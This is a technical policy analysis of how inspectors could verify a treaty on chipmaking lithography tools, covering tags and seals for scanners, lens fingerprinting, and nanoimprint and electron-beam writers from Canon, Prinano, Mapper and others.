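If two Chinese fabs each had an ASML scanner with the same number on its frame, inspectors could ask ASML which one was genuine. They have no such outside check for scanners built by Aishengna, which can put any number on any machine. Suppose inspectors see scanner number 7 at SMIC in March. In June China reports that number 7 has moved to Hua Hong, and inspectors find a scanner with that number there. It could be the same machine, or a second one while the first sits in a warehouse. A state could also put the number on the remains of a failed prototype, declare number 7 scrapped and keep the working scanner.

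A tag that the state could neither copy nor transfer would expose both tricks. Inspectors could also prove a violation by finding a single untagged scanner, since it would be undeclared. Tolk's *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components* describes a similar role for tags on mobile missiles. The tags showed that a missile was legal, and they let inspectors count missiles that were hard to gather in one place.

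Tags can't help with a scanner that inspectors never see, and they provide no record of a machine's history before tagging. Inspectors should therefore tag each machine when they first record it on the factory's test floor.

### The missile tags that START left out

In the mid-1980s the US Department of Energy hired Sandia National Laboratories to develop a tag for the first-stage motors of long-range missiles. A team working for the American military defeated an early version in about 1988. *US START TID Development Program* (Fuller, 2006) reports that the department then started a larger programme, in which one laboratory developed each tag and another tried to defeat it. The designers assumed that the other side had an unlimited budget and that no inspector would be watching the tag. The programme cost $30 million over six years, and two tags passed.

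Technicians make Sandia's improved reflective particle tag by mixing flakes of micaceous hematite, a shiny iron mineral, into a clear adhesive and painting it onto the item. The flakes set at random positions and angles, so the pattern of bright spots changes with the direction of the light. An inspector photographs the tag under at least two lamps, with the reader within about a millimetre of its earlier position. A computer then aligns the new images with the old ones and subtracts them. A forger would have to place thousands of flakes very accurately, and the adhesive should break into small pieces if anyone tries to peel it off. Tolk, who worked at Sandia, wrote in the early 1990s that nobody had demonstrated a practical way to copy a properly designed tag.

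The other was an ultrasonic tag from the Pacific Northwest laboratory. It used sound to read the natural structure of the missile's skin and added nothing to the missile.

START relied on what Fuller calls "host supplied, host applied" identifiers rather than high-technology tags. The US State Department's *Annex 6 Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines them as non-repeating production numbers, which each side put on its own missiles for mobile launchers. Fuller thinks one or both governments may have found the high-technology tags too complicated or too intrusive, though the choice may also have been a matter of political convenience.

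New START, the successor treaty of 2010, extended the numbers to all long-range land-based and submarine-launched missiles and to heavy bombers. Under its *Annex on Inspection Activities*, a missile's or bomber's number could never change. For a missile in a launch canister, the number was marked on the first stage and copied on the canister. Inspectors could read it from a spot their escort chose.

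Baker finds no known major failure under New START or START, so numbers applied by the host can be part of a working verification system. But satellites can see a silo or a bomber and can't see a scanner inside a fab, so verification would have to rely more on the scanner's number.

### How the IAEA reads its seals

The IAEA has far more experience with seals than any other inspectorate. It verified more than 24,000 of them in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, a handbook from 2011, stresses that inspectors have to examine the container and the wire as well as the seal itself. The main types work as follows:

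| Seal | What makes each one unique | How inspectors check it |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cap, in use since the 1960s | Scratches and solder smears inside the cap | Cut it off, take it to Vienna and compare it with images from installation |
| COBRA, a fibre-optic loop | The random arrangement of the fibre ends, and reflective particles in the body | Shine light into the loop and compare the pattern on the spot |
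| Ultrasonic bolt | Metal discs at random positions inside | Send sound pulses through it; a part that breaks on removal shows whether anyone has undone it |
| EOSS, an electronic seal | Secret digital keys | Read its log, which gives the time and length of every opening |
| Field verifiable passive seal | Patterns etched into its aluminium and polycarbonate parts | Use a handheld reader on the spot |

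The last of these is gradually replacing the metal cap. With the old seal, an inspector might not learn of tampering until after leaving the country. Inspectors can check the new one on the spot, and it needs no batteries or maintenance.

EOSS sends a light pulse around its fibre loop about eight times a second to check that the loop is closed, and it erases its cryptographic keys if someone opens its housing. A newer electronic seal, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, has begun to replace it. The IAEA reported in August 2025 that eight facilities in four states had the new seal. It also described a laser curtain that detects anyone entering a storage area, so inspectors don't have to seal every cask. A similar curtain could be used in a warehouse of unused scanners.

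Even the best seal gives inspectors no information until they can read it. In June 2026, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said the first goal of any visit to Iran would be to check whether the agency's seals were intact (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). Five months later, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites.

### How seals have done in independent tests

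The best-known assessment, *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002), reported on 198 seals in addition to those in an earlier study by the same team at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The seals ranged from cheap and simple to expensive and high-tech, and many were in critical use. The team defeated every one quickly, with low-tech methods available to almost anyone. Price was a poor guide to how well a seal worked, and the high-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many of the simple ones. Johnston and colleagues thought that simple changes to a seal, or to how people used it, could often improve it dramatically, but that users almost never made them.

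These results are more than 20 years old and don't cover the IAEA's newest seals. The agency also requires an independent assessment of every sealing system before inspectors use it. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (Brockman, Johnston and colleagues, 2010) warns that failing this assessment after a long development can waste years of work. It recommends including the assessors in the design team from the start, even though this costs more and takes longer. The IAEA developed an improved adhesive seal this way.

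The IAEA's 2025 report says the agency's electronic seals and other field systems were available more than 99.9 percent of the time. That figure measures how rarely they break down, and is little evidence of how well they would resist a government that wanted to open them.

A treaty on scanners should assume that a state could defeat some of the seals. If each seal revealed tampering only half the time and attempts were independent, a state that opened three sealed scanners would have a seven-in-eight chance of being caught. Attempts on seals of the same design probably wouldn't be independent, because a method that worked on one would work on the others. Inspectors should therefore use at least two designs. They should also replace seals regularly, because the longer a seal stays in place, the more time the state has to plan.

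### What a cleanroom would allow

Engineers designed these devices for missiles and nuclear material and would have to adapt them for scanners. Fabs filter dust out of their air, but the reflective particle tag is made of a crushed mineral that contains iron. A loose flake could ruin a chip, and the iron could contaminate the silicon. Adhesives also give off vapours, which deep ultraviolet light can turn into a film on the lens.

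Inspectors could reduce both risks by tagging the scanner at the factory, well away from the path of the light and the wafer. A clear overcoat would hold the flakes in place, and the adhesive could cure fully before the final cleaning. Making the tag elsewhere and bolting it on as a small plate would be cleaner still, but the state could then move the plate to another machine. Tolk's design resists transfer because the adhesive that attaches the tag is also part of the random pattern. *Development of a Non-contact Reader System for Reflective Particle Tags*, by Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, describes a reader that does not touch the tag, which would help on later visits.

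The moving parts should carry no seal or tag. At the acceleration of 37.5 metres per second squared calculated earlier for a fast wafer stage, a 10-gram seal would pull on the stage with nearly 0.4 newtons, and the pull would be uneven if the seal sat on one side. The stage's motors also contain strong magnets that could disturb an electronic seal, and steel parts in the seal could disturb the motors. Inspectors and the maker could settle most arguments about whether the marks affect performance by measuring overlay before and after fitting them.

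If a fab still refused to have anything attached to its scanners, the treaty could borrow the Buddy Tag, which Sandia proposed in the early 1990s for cases where the host objects to attached tags as unsafe or intrusive. *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept*, by DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, describes its main innovation as separating the tag from the item. The state could receive one tag for each declared scanner and keep it nearby, so a fab with six scanners and five tags would have one scanner too many. The tags would help inspectors check the number of scanners, but inspectors couldn't tell if the state had swapped one scanner for another.

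### Which part to mark, and what happens at a repair

The frame is the easiest part to mark, but a mark there would reveal little once engineers had replaced the main modules, as with the Shenzhen prototype. The lens is a better choice for the same reasons it is the best component to count. Inspectors could put the tag on the lens's metal barrel, away from the glass, and copy its number onto an outside panel, much as New START had the number on a missile's first stage copied onto its canister. They would normally read the number on the panel and occasionally open the panel to check the tag.

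The registry entry should then stay with the lens. If a fab moved a lens from scanner A to scanner B, B would take over A's entry, and the registry would list A as a frame without a lens. Replacing the stage would not move the entry, but it might change the scanner's overlay and throughput, so it should require a new test exposure. The fixed base of the stage could carry its own tag.

Seals are harder to fit in with normal work than tags, because engineers often open a scanner's service panels. Inspectors should seal the joint between the lens and the frame rather than the panels, since routine repairs don't disturb that joint. An electronic seal there would log each opening, and inspectors could compare the log with the fab's service records.

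If a repair did involve that joint, the fab could not wait days for an inspector. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* notes that the IAEA lets operators apply seals or remove them, but not both. Under the same rule, a fab's engineers could remove a seal after giving notice. Inspectors would later fit a new one and could use the tag still on the lens to confirm that the same lens had gone back in.

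Technicians will break seals by accident. Under standard nuclear safeguards, a state must send the IAEA a special report if containment or surveillance changes unexpectedly, and the agency treats evidence of tampering as a possible anomaly to investigate. A scanner treaty could adopt both rules and require the report within a day or two. A fab that reported one broken seal would face few consequences, but repeated breaks would lead to more inspection visits.

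The workload would be small. Inspectors would need about 758 seals to put two on each of the 29 immersion scanners that China may have built by the end of 2027 and on each of the roughly 350 from ASML. That is about 3 percent of the number of seals the IAEA verified in 2025.

### Reading a scanner's own flaws

Inspectors may also be able to identify a scanner by flaws in its lens and stage, without attaching anything. No two lenses are polished exactly alike, so each shifts parts of the image by slightly different amounts. Each stage also has its own small position errors. Inspectors could look for both kinds of error on wafers from a test exposure. The lens's errors repeat in every field, while the stage's errors depend on where the field lies on the wafer. Errors in the mask also repeat in every field, so inspectors would need to use the same mask each time or subtract its known errors.

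The two overlay limits for ASML's NXT:1980Di, 1.6 nanometres on the same machine and 2.5 against a reference wafer, suggest that the differences between scanners are large enough to measure. If the errors are independent, these differences account for about √(2.5² − 1.6²), or 1.9 nanometres. Averaging over twelve wafers would cut the random error from 1.6 nanometres to about 0.5, so at a typical mark the machine's own error would be about four times the noise. With 49 marks in each field, two scanners would be unlikely to match by chance. This estimate is rough because the published figures are limits and some of the error drifts slowly instead of varying at random.

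The bigger doubt is whether a scanner's fingerprint stays stable. Lenses warm up in use, parts age, and engineers recalibrate scanners to remove the errors that make up the fingerprint. A changed fingerprint might therefore mean a new lens or just routine servicing. Inspectors would do best to rely on the fine errors that adjustment can't remove.

It is also unclear how hard a fingerprint would be to copy. Fuller concluded from the missile programme that features buried in an item or spread throughout it were among the most secure marks. This suggests that a lens would be hard to copy, since even its maker would struggle to polish a second one with the same flaws. But inspectors would read a flat map of errors on a wafer, and Tolk sets out the principle that any two-dimensional pattern can be duplicated. The scanner's software can shift the image, so it might imitate the coarser parts of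 another machine's map.

The ultrasonic missile tag is the closest precedent for such a fingerprint, and it withstood deliberate attempts to defeat it. It is unclear whether anyone has tested a scanner's lens or stage errors this way. A trial could start with a few dozen ASML scanners of the same model. Researchers would measure wafers printed by each scanner, repeat this after a year that included normal servicing, and see whether a laboratory could match the new wafers to the old ones without knowing which machine had printed them. Then the scanners' own engineers would try to make one machine pass for another. Until fingerprints pass such a trial, they could justify a closer look at a scanner whose tag seemed wrong, but they shouldn't replace the tag.

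## Nanoimprint machines from Canon and Prinano

Nanoimprint machines have no lens for inspectors to count, tag or examine for flaws. They press a patterned plate, called a template, into liquid resist and harden the resist around it. Canon sells one that makes lines 14 nanometres wide, while ASML's immersion scanners can make lines about 38 nanometres wide in one exposure. The Chinese start-up Prinano claims lines under 10 nanometres. A registry that ranked tools by their finest line would put these machines ahead of every DUV scanner, yet there is no public sign that anyone makes advanced logic chips with them.

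### How a template prints a field

Koch and Patel (2025), in *Nanoimprint Lithography*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe how Canon's machine patterns one field of 26 by 33 millimetres:

1. An inkjet head lays droplets of resist on the field in about a third of a second, in an arrangement that suits the template's pattern.
2. Gas pressure makes the template bulge by about 10 micrometres, so that its centre touches the resist first. The machine then lets it flatten, which pushes surplus resist outwards.
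3. The machine pauses for a fraction of a second while resist fills the grooves. Microscopes look through the clear template at alignment marks on the wafer, and the machine moves the template sideways to match them. Sixteen small actuators can also bend it, and a laser can warm chosen spots to stretch it slightly.
4. A flash of ultraviolet light hardens the resist.
5. The machine lifts the template off in less than a tenth of a second and moves the wafer to the next field.

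Each field takes about 1.3 seconds, and tasks such as changing wafers add roughly 10 percent. A wafer with 100 fields would therefore take about 143 seconds, which agrees with Koch and Patel's maximum of 25 wafers an hour. Canon combines four such stations to reach 100 wafers an hour.

### Why the template has to be full size

A nanoimprint machine shapes the resist by pressing a template against it, so the resolution formula for scanners doesn't apply. The ultraviolet flash only hardens the resist, so its wavelength doesn't limit how fine the pattern can be. The machine can print about as finely as the template can be carved, provided the pattern survives when the template separates from the resist.

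The drawback is that the template needs the same dimensions as the finished pattern. A scanner's lens shrinks the mask's image to a quarter of its size, so a 20-nanometre line on the wafer is 80 nanometres wide on the mask, but it has to be 20 nanometres wide on a template. Advanced masks also carry small helper features that never print, and Koch and Patel put the smallest of these at about 40 nanometres, still twice the size of what a template for an advanced chip would need. Huxiu's *深圳光芯片公司接收国产纳米压印设备 单片成本仅为DUV十分之一* (2026) points out that a 20-nanometre flaw in the template also leaves a 20-nanometre mark on the wafer, whereas a scanner's lens would reduce a flaw of that size to 5 nanometres.

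An electron-beam mask writer takes at least eight hours to write a modern mask pattern, so template makers use it only for a master. They imprint the master's pattern into other glass plates, and these copies pattern the wafers. *Metrology Requirements for Nanoimprint Lithography* (Resnick, 2026), a set of slides from a Canon subsidiary, gives a target of four copies an hour for Canon's copying machine, the FPA-1100NR2. In one test, feature positions on three copies of the same master differed by only about 0.4 nanometres.

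Dai Nippon Printing (DNP), which makes templates for Canon's machine, announced one with 10-nanometre lines in December 2025. DNP draws a coarser pattern with an electron beam, then doubles the number of lines by depositing and etching extra material, much as a fab does in multipatterning. It has begun evaluation work and wants to start mass production in 2027 (DNP, 2025). It presents the template as a replacement for "a portion" of the EUV process, suited to customers that have no EUV production. China's chipmakers fit that description, though DNP doesn't mention them. DNP is targeting sales of 4 billion yen (about $26 million) for its whole nanoimprint business in the 2030 financial year, so it doesn't seem to expect imprinting to displace much EUV by then.

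### Canon's machine and who has it

Canon put its machine, the FPA-1200NZ2C, on sale in October 2023. Canon's *FPA-1200NZ2C* lists a linewidth of 14 nanometres, an overlay of 4 nanometres or better and a wafer size of 300 mm. The machine costs several billion yen (a billion yen is about $6.4 million), according to TrendForce's *China’s Prinano Claims 8-inch Photonic Chip Mass Production Using Nanoimprint Tech* (2026).

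The only publicly confirmed buyer seems to be the Texas Institute for Electronics, a consortium supported by the University of Texas at Austin. Canon shipped it a machine in September 2024 for research and prototypes (Canon, 2024). *Canon finds first customer for nanoimprint tool* (van Gerven, 2024) reported that this was Canon's first official sale and that the company hoped to sell 10 to 20 machines a year within three to five years. The memory makers Kioxia, of Japan, and Micron, of the United States, have also tried the machine. Koch and Patel say the two companies tested it either in their own research fabs or by running wafers with Canon, so it is unclear how many machines they have.

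Huxiu also writes that the South Korean memory maker SK hynix has taken a machine for tests on flash memory, and that Canon's technology has reached high-volume production. The claim about high-volume production is doubtful. Tom's Hardware's *New 1.4nm nanoimprint lithography template could reduce the need for EUV steps* reports that, as of late 2025, no foundry had committed to using nanoimprint in volume. In March 2026 Resnick still described defects as the measure that "will decide" how chipmakers use the method in production.

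Canon no longer relies on nanoimprint alone to move beyond its KrF scanners. In November 2026 it announced a dry 193-nanometre scanner, its first new one in 24 years, and kept the nanoimprint machine in its range (辛 (2026), in *时隔24年，佳能再次推出ArF干式半导体光刻机新产品 以丰富产品阵容满足半导体制造多样化需求*).

### Defects and the life of a template

Some defects occur once, for example when resist fails to fill a groove or a thin line collapses. Others repeat because a particle has damaged the template, which then stamps the same flaw into every later field.

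Canon measured defects 32 times over five months on a test pattern with lines of 20-odd nanometres. The highest result was 0.03 defects per square centimetre, which is good enough for mass production of 3D NAND, the flash memory used for storage, according to Resnick's slides. The slides also give a template's life as 80 lots, or about 2,000 wafers at the usual 25 wafers per lot. Koch and Patel report that customers trying the machine got about 50 wafers from a template. A mask in a scanner lasts for well over 100,000 wafers.

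Whether the method is practical depends on whether a template lasts for 2,000 wafers or 50. At 25 wafers an hour, the first would last 80 hours and the second two. Koch and Patel say that inspecting a template takes about as long as wearing it out, so a four-station machine would need four inspection tools. Canon's own figures don't solve this problem. According to Resnick's slides, electron-beam inspection is too slow and faster optical inspection can't resolve the smallest flaws. Repair of the finest patterns is "largely untested".

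Particles may explain much of the gap. At a February 2025 conference of the optics society SPIE, Kioxia and Canon reported that particles damage a template by pushing sideways on its features, and that stiffer particles do more harm. A thicker film of resist under the pattern gave some protection. In a separate abstract, Kioxia described work on controlling dust, because permanent damage to templates drastically raises running costs. Both abstracts are in the conference programme, *Novel Patterning Technologies*. A year earlier, a Canon engineer had said that most of the defects in the company's tests were already on the wafers when they entered the machine. If so, Canon could get 2,000 wafers from a template on clean test wafers while a chipmaker got 50 on wafers that had been through dozens of other machines. Neither side has published a full trial on production wafers, and Canon's particle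 chart stops in 2023, so the slides don't show that the problem has eased since the customers complained.

Other work presented in 2025 shows why the machine is hard to speed up. Fujifilm explained that resist needs time to spread, so a shorter wait leaves more unfilled grooves. Chemicals that help the template release cleanly make the resist spread even more slowly. Canon tried thinning the resist with solvent, which evaporates before the template comes down. A title in SPIE's *Novel Patterning Technologies 2026* (2026) suggests that researchers were presenting work toward half-pitches between 10 and 19 nanometres in February 2026.

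### Memory first, perhaps some logic

Canon's first argument for using nanoimprint to make logic chips is lower cost. One imprint can form a pattern that would take an immersion scanner several exposures, and it can shape two levels of a structure at once, such as a wire and the contact beneath it. Koch and Patel, though sceptical, accept that a four-station machine probably costs about a tenth as much as an EUV scanner. Allowing for the machine's lower speed, they estimate that its cost per wafer is about a quarter of the scanner's, excluding templates.

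They also think its overlay is about four times too large, apparently comparing the 4 nanometres in its specification with the 1 nanometre or so that the newest scanners reach. Resnick's slides show better results for a layer imprinted over one printed by an immersion scanner. The error averaged 2.4 nanometres in one direction and 2.2 in the other, though on the best wafer the largest single error was 6.3. These are Canon's own measurements, and the machine reads alignment marks only at the corners of each field, whereas ASML's scanners read about ten times as many marks. Still, 2.4 nanometres is close to the 2.5 that ASML specifies for its NXT:1980Di, a scanner good enough for 7 nm chips. The overlay objection is therefore strong for the newest chips but much weaker for the chips made in China that might concern a treaty's members.

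Resolution probably isn't the obstacle either. Kioxia and Micron have suggested that rough edges on the template would force them to split patterns with features below 20 nanometres, so the practical limit may be nearer 20 nanometres than 14. That would still be fine enough for the tightest wiring in a 7 nm process.

Defects are a much better reason for doubt. Take the highest rate on Canon's chart, 0.03 per square centimetre, and suppose that any defect ruins a chip:

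| Imprinted layers | AI chip of 8 cm² that survive | Memory chips of 0.7 cm² that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 98% |
| 2 | 62% | 96% |
| 10 | 9% | 81% |

The memory figures are too pessimistic, because memory chips have spare cells that can replace faulty ones. Damage to the template widens the difference between memory and AI chips. The largest AI chips nearly fill a field, so one serious flaw in the template would spoil every chip printed until somebody replaced the template. A field holds about 12 of the memory chips in the table, so the same flaw would affect only one chip in each field.

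Memory makers can also use the method on only some layers of a chip. Tomohiro Iwaki of Micron told a 2024 conference that it could take over the less demanding layers of DRAM, the working memory in computers, at pitches between those that suit DUV and EUV. He said it already met the general overlay requirement, but that defects still needed checking and templates might cost too much (SPIE's *Nanoimprint lithography coming into its own*). *Nanoimprint performance improvements for high volume semiconductor device manufacturing* (Shudo, Torii and colleagues, 2024) puts the overlay allowance for critical DRAM layers at 2.1 to 2.8 nanometres once half-pitches reach 14 nanometres. Canon's average of 2.4 nanometres falls within that range, and flash memory tolerates larger overlay errors.

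So memory is the more likely use, but the machine would still matter to an AI treaty because the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips consists of stacked DRAM. A state that could print DRAM more easily would have one fewer bottleneck in producing those chips.

For logic, the risk is that a fab with immersion scanners imprints only one or two of its tightest layers. By the rough figures above, 62 percent of large AI chips would survive two imprinted layers, which a state without EUV might accept. Tom's Hardware expects nanoimprint to replace EUV on a few layers at most. Koch and Patel think a commercial chipmaker would be foolish to rely on the machine, but concede that SMIC or a Huawei company might try it because they have nothing better.

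### Prinano's two machines

Prinano, based in Hangzhou, delivered its first machine for chipmaking, the PL-SR, in August 2025 to a Chinese customer it did not name. Like Canon's, it jets droplets of resist and imprints the wafer step by step. The company claims linewidths below 10 nanometres, but the machine's overlay and throughput were unclear at the time (van Gerven (2025), in *China’s Prinano delivers first domestic nanoimprint litho tool*) and still seem to be unpublished. According to TrendForce's *China’s Prinano Delivers First Homegrown Nanoimprint Lithography Machine, Challenging Canon* (2025), the Chinese trade site ICsmart wrote that the machine beat Canon's on linewidth but could not be assumed to make 5 nm logic chips, and that it was better suited to flash memory.

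The PL-AS, which reached the Shenzhen company Litra in June 2026, instead uses an air cushion to press one large template onto the whole wafer at once. Litra uses it to make photonic chips, which handle light rather than electrical signals, on 200 mm wafers. Prinano says this costs a tenth as much as DUV. Huxiu presents that figure as a result from mass production, but its article appeared the day after the machine arrived. Liu notes in *Chinese start-up claims nanoimprint tech can mass-produce optical chips without ASML gear* that people still debate the method's volumes, yields and value for other chips.

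| | Canon FPA-1200NZ2C | Prinano PL-SR | Prinano PL-AS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finest line | 14 nm | Under 10 nm | Under 10 nm |
| Overlay or alignment | 4 nm or better | Unpublished | Below 100 nm |
| Area per imprint | 26 × 33 mm | From 20 × 20 mm | Whole wafer |
| Wafers an hour | 25 per station | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Known use | Research and trials | Unnamed specialty chipmaker | Photonic chips |

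The PL-AS beats Canon's machine on linewidth, but a processor's layers also have to line up. Suppose a chip has wires 20 nanometres wide with 20-nanometre gaps, and the next layer has to put a contact on one of them. A contact that lands 4 nanometres to one side still mostly covers the wire, while one that lands 100 nanometres off misses by two or three wires. The dry 193-nanometre scanner in the Chinese government guideline prints lines more than six times as wide as those claimed for the PL-AS, but its overlay (the alignment error between layers) is below 8 nanometres, so it would be far better at stacking the layers of a processor.

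Pressing the whole wafer at once is probably part of the reason. If a template is too large by one part in a million, the error is 100 nanometres at the edge of a 200 mm wafer but only about 21 at the corner of one of Canon's fields, and Canon's machine can correct each field separately. Photonic chips tolerate poor alignment because they usually have fewer than ten layers and sometimes only three or four, according to Huxiu. TrendForce reports that Prinano does not intend to compete in AI chips. The PL-SR is therefore the machine to watch. If its overlay turned out to be 5 nanometres, it would belong with Canon's machine, and an inspector couldn't determine its overlay from anything Prinano has published.

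### What inspectors could see

A two-station version of Canon's machine is 2.7 metres wide, 6.6 metres deep and 2.8 metres high, about the size of a large delivery van. Inspectors could hardly overlook one on a fab floor, but most of the methods that work for scanners would fail. The machine has no excimer laser or projection lens, so the component balance would miss it and an X-ray at the factory gate would show no column of glass. Its power use wouldn't reveal it either, since Koch and Patel estimate that it draws about 100 kilowatts, less than a tenth of what an EUV scanner draws.

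The registry form should also change to focus on overlay and throughput for nanoimprint machines, and list the templates on site separately, because the template determines the resolution. A machine that prints 40-nanometre lines on inspection day could print 14-nanometre lines the next morning with a different template. Inspectors could test the machine with their own fine template, but if the owner made it underperform, they could not calculate a resolution limit from wavelength and aperture as they can for an optical scanner. They could also check for the microscopes, actuators and heating laser of a precise alignment system, since a machine without them is unlikely to make advanced logic.

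For Canon's machines, a treaty could start from supplier records. Canon knows where it shipped each one, and DNP should know where it sent templates. But Koch and Patel point out that Japanese export controls don't stop a buyer from re-exporting a machine, so Canon's records may show only the first customer. TrendForce reports that Canon's chief executive has confirmed the machine is restricted for China. A machine found there would therefore probably have arrived through an intermediary, and its serial number would help inspectors trace it.

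Prinano doesn't buy complete machines from an outside supplier, so inspectors would have no supplier's records to compare with its own. It also develops its own resists. Inspectors would have to rely on its build files, its customers' records and visits. Huxiu reports that another Chinese firm, Tianren Weina in Qingdao, can build 30 nanoimprint machines a year, many of them for optical parts in augmented-reality glasses. A third Chinese firm, Suda Weige, builds machines for its own production of optical films, so there are no sales records for them. Registering every imprint machine would bring in these tools and many in universities, which is a good reason to set the limit by overlay.

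Canon has made the definition harder to write with a related process that levels a wafer by pressing a flat glass plate into liquid on its surface. Canon (2026) says the process can reduce unevenness across a whole 300 mm wafer to 5 nanometres or less. A levelling machine prints no pattern and shouldn't fall under the definition, but it works much like a whole-wafer imprint machine. The treaty could exempt it if its owner declares it and inspectors can confirm that it has only blank plates.

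Templates wear out, so counting them could help inspectors check how much a fab prints, which counting masks can't do. If DNP delivered 1,000 copies to a fab, the fab could print one layer on at most 2 million wafers based on the template lifetime in Canon's slides, or 50,000 based on the customers' figure. That range is too wide to be much use until someone publishes reliable lifetimes. The copying machines would be easier to track. Resnick mentions two of the current model, one at DNP and one in the Japanese city of Utsunomiya, and an older tool at DNP. A fab with its own copying machine would need only a master from outside. By making four copies an hour, that machine could keep two of Canon's four-station machines running even if each template lasted for just 50 wafers. A registry should therefore list every machine that copies templates at these dimensions, including any that Prinano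 builds for itself.

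## Electron-beam and other maskless writers for wafers

An electron beam draws the original patterns for the templates in nanoimprint machines. A similar beam can draw a circuit straight onto the wafer, a method called direct write. This method needs no mask, template or projection lens, and a fab can change the pattern by loading a new file. Some of these machines draw lines 8 nanometres wide, far finer than a DUV scanner can print. But they are so slow that none makes advanced chips in volume.

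### How long a beam takes to write a wafer

A high voltage accelerates electrons through a vacuum, and lenses made of electric or magnetic fields focus them to a tiny spot on the resist. The electrons change the resist chemically, as light does in a scanner. Deflectors steer the spot over a small area, and a switch turns the beam off wherever the pattern is blank. The stage then moves the wafer to the next area.

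Each square centimetre of resist needs a certain amount of electric charge, called the dose, and the beam's current is the rate at which it delivers charge. The writing time is therefore:

time = dose × written area ÷ beam current

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 707 square centimetres. If the pattern covers half of it and the resist needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, the beam has to deliver about 35,300 microcoulombs for each layer:

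| Total beam current | Time to write one layer |
|---|---|
| 1 nanoampere | 409 days |
| 100 nanoamperes | 4.1 days |
| 1 microampere | 9.8 hours |
| 10 microamperes | 59 minutes |

The first row is realistic for fine work. Peking University's *Electron Beam Lithography System* describes a Japanese machine that draws its finest lines, 8 nanometres wide, with a current of 1 nanoampere. In a purchase specification, Tsinghua University asks for a similar machine with currents of up to 100 nanoamperes.

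The deflectors also limit writing speed. Tsinghua wants a scanning frequency of at least 100 megahertz, or 100 million spots a second. If the spots are 10 nanometres apart, covering half a wafer requires about 350 trillion of them. Writing that many at 100 megahertz would take 41 days, however strong the beam.

A more sensitive resist would need a smaller dose but produce a rougher pattern. At 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, about 400 electrons land on a square 8 nanometres wide, and the number varies randomly by about 5 percent from square to square. At a tenth of the dose, only 40 land, and the variation rises to about 16 percent.

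### Why more current blurs the beam

Increasing an electron beam's current makes its spot larger, for two reasons. First, electrons repel each other. In an ordinary machine they all pass through a crossover, a narrow point where the lenses bring them together, and the more electrons there are, the more they push each other off course. Second, a source emits only limited current in any one direction, so to collect more, the machine has to accept electrons at wider angles, which the lenses focus less accurately.

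Many weak beams avoid most of this problem. A thousand beams of 1 nanoampere deliver 1 microampere between them, and each can stay sharp. But the maker has to build thousands of nearly identical lenses, switch each beam separately and join up the areas they write. To write one wafer an hour with spots 10 nanometres apart, the machine would also need about 200 billion on-off instructions a second.

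The Russian many-beam design described earlier relies on the same idea. By August 2026 its developers had built and tested the part that emits the beams, but not the whole machine, according to TechRadar's *Russia's new lithograph could arrive already behind the rest of the world*.

### Mapper's 65,000 beams

The most ambitious attempt to build a many-beam machine for chip production came from Mapper, a Dutch company that shares its name with the Moscow plant due to receive a Russian stepper. Mikroniek's *Maskless electron beam lithography* (2009) reports that its early design fitted 13,000 beams into a column the size of a milk carton. Slot, Wieland and colleagues, who worked at Mapper, explain that the machine split the electrons from one source and gave each beam its own tiny lenses, so the beams never met at a crossover. Light signals carried the pattern to the switches that turned the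 beams on and off. As the stage moved the wafer along, each beam swept from side to side over a strip 2 micrometres wide, so the 13,000 strips together covered 26 millimetres, the width of a scanner's field.

Mapper wanted to write ten wafers an hour. For the 22 nm generation, it planned to split each beam into 49 smaller ones, for a total of about 650,000. Together they would have carried a little under 200 microamperes, enough to write the example wafer in just over three minutes and leave time to load and align it.

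Mapper's FLX-1200, installed at the French research institute CEA-Leti, used about a tenth of those beams. CEA gives the number as 66,738 (49 × 1,362). The machine was meant to pattern one wafer an hour for the 28 nm generation, but by August 2017 it needed 85 minutes per wafer. It drew dense lines 42 nanometres wide, nearly as fine as an immersion scanner prints in one exposure, though their width varied by 8 nanometres. Neighbouring strips could be misaligned by 12 nanometres, and the overlay error was 15 nanometres, much too large for a 7 nm chip.

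Mapper went bankrupt on December 28, 2018. A month later, ASML (2019) announced that it would buy the company's intellectual property and offer jobs to its research and assembly staff. The researchers were to start on ASML's own projects. ASML's EUV scanners were entering commercial production around then, which probably left little market for a slower rival.

Mapper's technology may still be in use. In October 2025 the American company SecureFoundry introduced a machine with 65,000 electron beams (Vardhan, 2025, *SecureFoundry Redefines Chipmaking with Hyper-Beam Array Lithography System*). The design comes from Europe, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SecureFoundry aims to redefine chipmaking with Hyper-Beam Array (HBA) Lithography System*. The article doesn't mention Mapper, but the number of beams matches that of Mapper's machine. SecureFoundry says its machine patterned a 100 mm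 wafer in 15 minutes. A 300 mm wafer has nine times the area and would take about two and a quarter hours at that rate.

If this is a Mapper machine, it now runs in a secure American facility, its maker no longer exists, and a different company owns the intellectual property. Inspectors who wanted supplier records would first have to find out who has them. A treaty could require that a bankrupt toolmaker's files go to the inspectorate.

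### Multibeam's machines and their customers

Multibeam, a Californian company, sells a less ambitious machine, in which several small electron columns write different parts of the wafer at once. Multibeam's *Our Products* gives a typical speed of one or two wafers an hour for each writing chamber, and a machine can have up to three chambers. The finest features are 30 nanometres wide if they stand alone and 50 in dense patterns. Overlay error is typically less than 30 percent of the linewidth, or under 15 nanometres for 50-nanometre lines.

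The speed rises to up to 25 wafers an hour when the machine only writes an identifying code on each chip. The codes cover a tiny part of the wafer, so by the formula writing them takes very little time, and handling and alignment probably take most of the rest. A scanner can't easily do this because its mask prints the same pattern in every field. Mapper and CEA-Leti had also turned to chip marking by 2018, and CEA reported that several manufacturers wanted to try it.

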